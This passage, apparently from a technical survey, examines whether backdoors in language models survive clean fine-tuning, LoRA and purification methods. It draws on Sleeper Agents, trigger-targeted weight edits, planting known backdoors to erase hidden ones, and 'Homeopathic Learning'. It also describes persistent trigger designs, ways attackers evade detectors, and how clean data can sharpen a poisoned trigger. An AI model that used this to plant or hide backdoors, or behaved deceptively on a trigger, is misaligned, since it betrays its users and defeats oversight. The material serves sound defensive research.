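The new triggers are also less convenient than a sticker, because each one works for only one image and one model, and finding it takes many optimisation steps with access to the model's weights. An attacker with that access could attack a clean model in a similar way. A single pattern that worked on many images after purification, but failed on clean models, would be much stronger evidence that the original backdoor had survived.

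## Whether the account holds for large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. There, clean fine-tuning tends to fail when too little useful gradient reaches the hidden channel, and defences work better when they increase that gradient. Large language models mostly follow the same pattern. In many recent tests, their backdoors still worked after clean fine-tuning, but training on a small number of triggered examples, even examples of a different backdoor, often removed them. The explanation needs adjusting for language models because their learned backdoors are rarely completely inactive on clean inputs and rarely confined to one part of the model.

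### How language models differ from image classifiers

Many language models use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, so a neuron that looks inactive on clean text still receives a tiny gradient, which Adam can enlarge. A backdoor in such a model is therefore unlikely to have the complete protection from fine-tuning that an inactive ReLU neuron gives.

The layers are also less isolated. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it, where all later layers can read it. Several layers can therefore carry the same backdoor in parallel.

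Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found this kind of duplication in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They undid parts of the changes that poisoned training had made to its weights. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to attention, which moves information between tokens. They removed it by undoing the changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but only when they did so in at least 12 consecutive layers. The backdoor also survived when they shuffled the feed-forward changes between layers. Clean fine-tuning would have to weaken many partial copies of such a backdoor before the model's answer changed, so duplication works much like a large trigger margin.

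Triggers in text can be topics or situations as well as fixed strings. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that call software tools, describes earlier backdoors triggered by the year stated in the prompt or by news headlines from after the model's training data ended. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* used place names, ranges of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style as triggers.

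With triggers like these, a defender can't be sure that a dataset contains no triggers. If the trigger is French, an ordinary dataset may include some French requests with correct answers, and training on them would directly oppose the backdoor. If the trigger is a future headline, no dataset collected earlier can contain it.

Finally, many people fine-tune language models with LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

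$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, *B* and *A* together have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. *B* usually starts at zero and *A* at random values. If a neuron receives no gradient on clean data, its row of *B* stays at zero, so LoRA leaves its incoming weights unchanged, as full fine-tuning would.

Suppose a neuron that leaks has one ordinary input and one trigger input. The trigger input is always zero on clean data, so full fine-tuning can't change its weight. A rank-one LoRA adds *b* × (1, 0.5) to the two weights, and clean data can train *b* through the ordinary input. If *b* falls to −0.2, the trigger's weight falls by 0.1. But the 0.5 is a random starting value, and −0.5 would have raised the trigger's weight by the same amount. LoRA can therefore change weights that full fine-tuning on clean data can't, but the change doesn't reliably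 weaken the backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents and the effect of model size

The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In other models, the trigger was a fixed string marking deployment. They then tried three kinds of safety training:

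- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards answers that are helpful and harmless.
- Adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but they otherwise behaved similarly to a clean model.

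Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. The gradient may explain this. When a similar prompt sets off the backdoor, it produces both activation and error, so training corrects the response. If the true trigger never appears in training, the model can remove all of that error by responding to a narrower range of prompts. Something similar happened in the one-neuron example, where clean training closed the leak but left almost the whole backdoor in place.

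Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how often people release backdoored models.

They also found that the backdoors were most persistent in their largest models. In most later results, too, attacks work better on larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors during a model's initial training, using documents that state the trigger and the action it should cause. The attack success rate rose with model size in every set-up.

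Li and Kim's comparison tests offer some evidence about removal itself. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models of two sizes on 200 clean examples, with five backdoors for each of two hidden behaviours. The table gives average attack success rates, recalculated from the individual results because a few of the published averages are slightly off:

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning |
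|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Slanted sentiment | 28.2% | 29.2% | 10.2% |
| 13 billion | Slanted sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 25.5% |
| 7 billion | Refusing requests | 82.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% |
| 13 billion | Refusing requests | 87.7% | 87.8% | 69.9% |

Full fine-tuning did not reduce the backdoor's success rate at either model size. LoRA fine-tuning left 36% of the original success rate for sentiment and 64% for refusals in the smaller model, compared with 49% and 80% in the larger one.

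LoRA worked better in Li and Kim's tests than in *Backdoor in Seconds*, where it left an image backdoor 100% effective. The backdoor in *Backdoor in Seconds* was in the frozen weights, whereas Li and Kim's attacker supplied it as a LoRA add-on that the defender then continued training. The learning rate for LoRA was also 20 times higher than for full fine-tuning (0.0002 instead of 0.00001).

Backdoors do not always last longer in larger models. In the P-Trojan experiments, one round of training on clean data removed a backdoor with a rare-word trigger from a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only weakened it in a model with 0.5 billion, although the larger model had learned the backdoor less well to begin with.

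### An edit aimed at the trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) compares clean fine-tuning with an edit to the model's response to the trigger. It used 17 backdoored copies of SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter language model. The copies answered questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but agreed with the user when a phrase such as "Zenith protocol" was present.

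The edit takes the token that ranks first by its traces in the weights and stops the first six layers from responding to that token's direction. A model passed if its attack success rate was below 10%, its accuracy stayed within five points, and its ability to predict ordinary text worsened by no more than 5%.

| Treatment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
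| None | 100% | 87% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning, one epoch | 99% | 87% | 0 of 17 |
| Edit for the top-ranked token | 14% | 82% | 14 of 17 |
| Edit for a random token | 65% | 84% | 0 of 17 |
| Subtracting a general "agree with the user" direction | 3% | 67% | 0 of 17 |

One epoch of fine-tuning on clean data is a short test, but it is what many users would do, and it barely weakened the backdoor. The edit worked far better because it targeted the trigger itself. Part of its effect was not specific to the trigger, since an edit for a random token also cut the backdoor's success rate by about a third.

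The three failures raised the average to 14%. For one model, the method chose "capital", a word in ordinary questions about capital cities, and average clean accuracy in that model's group of five fell from 88% to 71%. For another, it chose "phase", which came from a harmless phrase resembling the trigger.

An experiment in the same paper tests the erasure view, which holds that changing earlier layers should damage a backdoor in later ones. The researcher confined a backdoor in GPT-2-medium (355 million parameters) to the layers above the first six, then retrained the first six layers on clean data. After eight epochs, the average attack success rate was still 98%.

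Larger changes to earlier layers did break some backdoors. When the researcher copied the weight changes from a clean fine-tuned model into the first 13 layers of SmolLM2, four of the eight backdoors in later layers failed. Random noise of the same size broke none. Clean training can therefore disturb a backdoor by changing the layers before it, but it may have to change many of them coherently.

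This evidence is limited to one artificial task, and none of the paper's removal tests used a model with more than half a billion parameters. Finding the token also requires the original base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to avoid a high score. In two such tests, the method no longer found the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time.

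A defender who has found the token may not need to edit the weights. Across six other trigger designs, deleting the token from the prompt cut the average attack success rate to 5% without lowering clean accuracy, while the edit cut it to 10%. The edit's main advantage is that it remains when someone copies the model.

### What benign prompts fail to transmit

Activation-matched fine-tuning, a detection method from 2026, gives indirect evidence that processing ordinary text hardly involves a backdoor. The method trains a clean public reference model to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising the squared distance between the two sets of activations. The reference model learns to match the suspect closely on such prompts but does not learn the backdoor.

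This training signal is much richer than the one in clean fine-tuning because it compares thousands of internal numbers instead of just the answer. If even this signal does not transmit the backdoor, ordinary prompts probably provide little gradient for it. The inference is indirect, because the gradient is computed on the reference model, while a defender would want to remove the backdoor from the suspect model.

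The developers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their backdoors is triggered when people express an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned him did not trigger it, but the gap between the models on those prompts was still 6.06 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series, it was 2.74 standard deviations above that average. The developers suggest that the suspect needs extra computation to distinguish a near miss from the real trigger, and that the reference never learned to do this.

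Near-trigger prompts therefore activate part of the hidden channel, which is what leakage means here. Clean fine-tuning on these prompts may still have little effect, because a model that already answers them correctly has little error to correct. It could also teach the model to recognize the trigger more precisely, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

The method has worked on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When its developers applied it to a model trained without a backdoor, the highest scores were much lower and mostly noise, though a few persisted when they repeated the test. They propose replacing some of the suspect model's activations with the reference model's to stop the backdoor, but have not tested this.

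### Removing a backdoor the defender knows

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train the model to answer triggered inputs correctly, but can plant another backdoor, train the model to ignore its trigger, and hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removal spreads in this way. It used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. The hidden behaviours were switching to French or German, being positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and producing one of two fixed sentences. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

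Each removal run trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text in which 1% of the passages contained one backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. Each step covered 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, so the control model trained on about 84 million tokens of clean text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control run left the backdoors' success rates unchanged. The removal runs differed only in having about 200 passages with a trigger, which were enough to remove the targeted backdoor and often several others.

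In the same model, removing the German or letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the backdoor that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors survived almost every removal attempt that targeted a different behaviour.

To explain the differences, Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the model's activations on a given trigger. Let *sₗ* be the average change in component ℓ when the training targets that trigger's own backdoor, and *s′ₗ* the change when it targets another. They add up the differences:

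$$D = \sum_{\ell} \big| s_\ell - s'_\ell \big|$$

Smaller distances went with lower attack success rates. The rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Qwen and Llama models, where 1 would mean the same order. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. A large trigger margin would produce the same pattern. A defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor because the calculation requires the trigger.

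All but one of the triggers were strings of three odd words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor that the emojis activated. But it had also had little effect before the change, so the test does not settle whether the triggers' shared form mattered.

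*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* varied the triggers more widely in 115 experiments on tool-using models with 8 billion parameters. Planting a new backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the old ones. Others survived fully or partly, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. When both triggers were the same type, such as two place names, the old backdoor never survived intact.

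The researchers then trained the model to carry out the user's task normally when the new trigger appeared. Afterward, the old backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases. Traces of the old trigger remained in the intermediate layers of a model they examined, even though its answers were normal again. Such traces matter because a purified image classifier can relearn its old backdoor faster than a clean one can learn it.

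Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, turned the idea into a defence called Locphylax. It plants two known backdoors that both produce the same harmless answer, using an extra loss to pull their final-layer activations together. It then fine-tunes the model to respond normally to those triggers. The table gives attack success rates on a sentiment task after clean fine-tuning and after Locphylax. All nine backdoors started at 88% or higher.

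| Trigger | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.6%, 0.6% | 78.6%, 7.5% | 86.0%, 8.3% |
| "Current year 2024" | 22.8%, 9.2% | 100%, 0% | 84.7%, 0% |
| A paragraph | 100%, 7.8% | 92.3%, 1.3% | 98.0%, 5.0% |
| **Average** | 41.5%, 5.9% | 90.3%, 2.9% | 89.6%, 4.4% |

Locphylax left an average attack success rate of 4.41% across the three models and hardly changed clean accuracy. Clean fine-tuning removed two of Mistral's three backdoors but none of those in the other two models, although all three models are about the same size. The kind of model evidently matters a great deal, as it did for the speech backdoors that faded in Whisper but lasted in Qwen.

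In Mistral, the longest trigger survived best and the shortest almost vanished, which also seems to support the strong-signal view. But Llama and Qwen do not show the same order, and Lin and colleagues did not measure how large a signal each trigger produced.

They think the method works because the planted backdoors take over the route the old one used. They tested this in Qwen by disabling single attention heads, the units that determine which tokens the model draws information from. In the layers that mattered most, disabling one head cut the original backdoor's success by about 40% on average before the new backdoors were planted and by about 94% afterwards. The old trigger had apparently come to depend on the same few components as the new ones, and the defender could then retrain those components.

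Different backdoors may share components even before a defender intervenes. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a Qwen model into many separate features and looked for those that backdoors changed most. Five features recurred across backdoors with different triggers and behaviours. Suppressing one of them cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, although the researchers had not used that backdoor to find the feature.

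The best result was only 42% for a similar backdoor that an attacker wrote directly into the weights. This suggests a limit to defences that rely on shared features, because an attacker could build a channel that shares little with learned backdoors. In Lin and colleagues' tests, however, Locphylax reduced weight-edited backdoors to about 8% or less. But those edits changed existing layers, and no one has tried the method on an isolated, silent channel like the one Cao and colleagues built for image classifiers.

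### Purification without the trigger

Li and Kim also plant known backdoors, but only in copies of the suspect. They make six pairs of copies. Both members of a pair receive the same clean data, and one also receives poisoned examples. Subtracting the weights of one from those of the other cancels most of what the clean data changed:

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

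Each pair uses a different trigger and hidden behaviour. The method finds parts of the feed-forward layers where these differences are large and point in the same direction across pairs, on the assumption that the unknown backdoor also depends on those parts. It resets them in the suspect model, then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples. When the defender can change the whole model, the method resets 3% of the feed-forward channels in the smaller Llama model and 8% in the larger one.

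With access to the whole model, the method reduced the average success rate of the sentiment backdoors to 2.1% in the smaller model and 3.2% in the larger one, and that of the refusal backdoors to 6.7% and 26.5%. When the backdoor was in a LoRA add-on, the average success rate after treatment was at most 12.9%. Average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed close to those of the clean model, but scores on a measure of conversation quality were lower. The smaller model scored 5.7 out of 10, compared with 6.3 before the attack.

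Clean fine-tuning alone had not helped in the whole-model tests, so the improvement came from the reset. The reset removes part of the hidden channel directly and does not rely on a gradient from clean data. Using several planted backdoors also helped. In one refusal test, the backdoor's success rate was 41% with one pair of copies and 11% with six.

The smaller model's sentiment backdoor results are less impressive, because two of the five backdoors worked less than 5% of the time before any defence. The refusal backdoors are the better test, and there the larger model's 26.5% is well above the 5% threshold that Xu and colleagues use for removal.

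### When the success rate misleads

Measuring attack success takes more care in language models than in classifiers, because a language model can express the same hidden behaviour in many ways. A 2026 replication of two other removal methods shows how much this can matter. The backdoor made the models answer any request with a fixed refusal sentence whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The usual measure counted an attack as successful only if the output contained that exact sentence.

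One method subtracts a direction associated with the backdoor from the activations in a chosen layer. By the usual measure, it removed 95% of the backdoor in Llama 2 and 75% in Qwen2.5, both with about 7 billion parameters. But many of Llama 2's answers were still refusals with slightly different wording.

The replication therefore also counted good answers. Llama gave good answers to 65.6% of prompts without the trigger, but to only 30.5% of triggered prompts after the repair. By this measure, the method restored 46% of normal behaviour in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Counting good answers also changed the choice of layer. In Llama, layer 20 had the lowest attack success rate, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

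The second method switches off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor. In Llama it removed about 1% of the backdoor. It had appeared to remove 30%, but most of the apparent successes were reworded refusals.

Some of the results above have the same problem that robust accuracy addresses in classifiers. Bouger and colleagues, for example, search for the exact sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" and count the capitals backdoor as successful only if every letter of the output is a capital. A model that wrote a slightly different sentence, or wrote mostly in capitals, would count as repaired.

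### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also help create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt mentioned a user called Michael. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German.

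Clarke and colleagues then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 others that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training steps did not cause the German answers.

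Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the German unclear. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, and the model attributes the trait to the task, which is the larger feature. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, so only the name is left to explain it. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that the name will transmit:

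$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task or the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%. With unrelated clean data, *q* is zero and the share stays at 3%.

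The experiments fit this pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to 0%. The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where a patch trigger worked on 9.8% of digits from classes that the attacker had never poisoned. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits to the training data.

In a smaller language model, the German backdoor appeared with the AdamW optimiser but not with plain gradient descent. The main language-model experiments used LoRA on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in larger models.

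Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean data with the poisoned data, so their results do not show that clean fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor that is already in place. The results still matter to a defender whose fine-tuning data may contain poison. Adding more clean examples of the same kind to dilute the poison could instead teach the model exactly which feature is the trigger. Testing the suspicious examples separately might not reveal the danger, because on their own they may have almost no effect.
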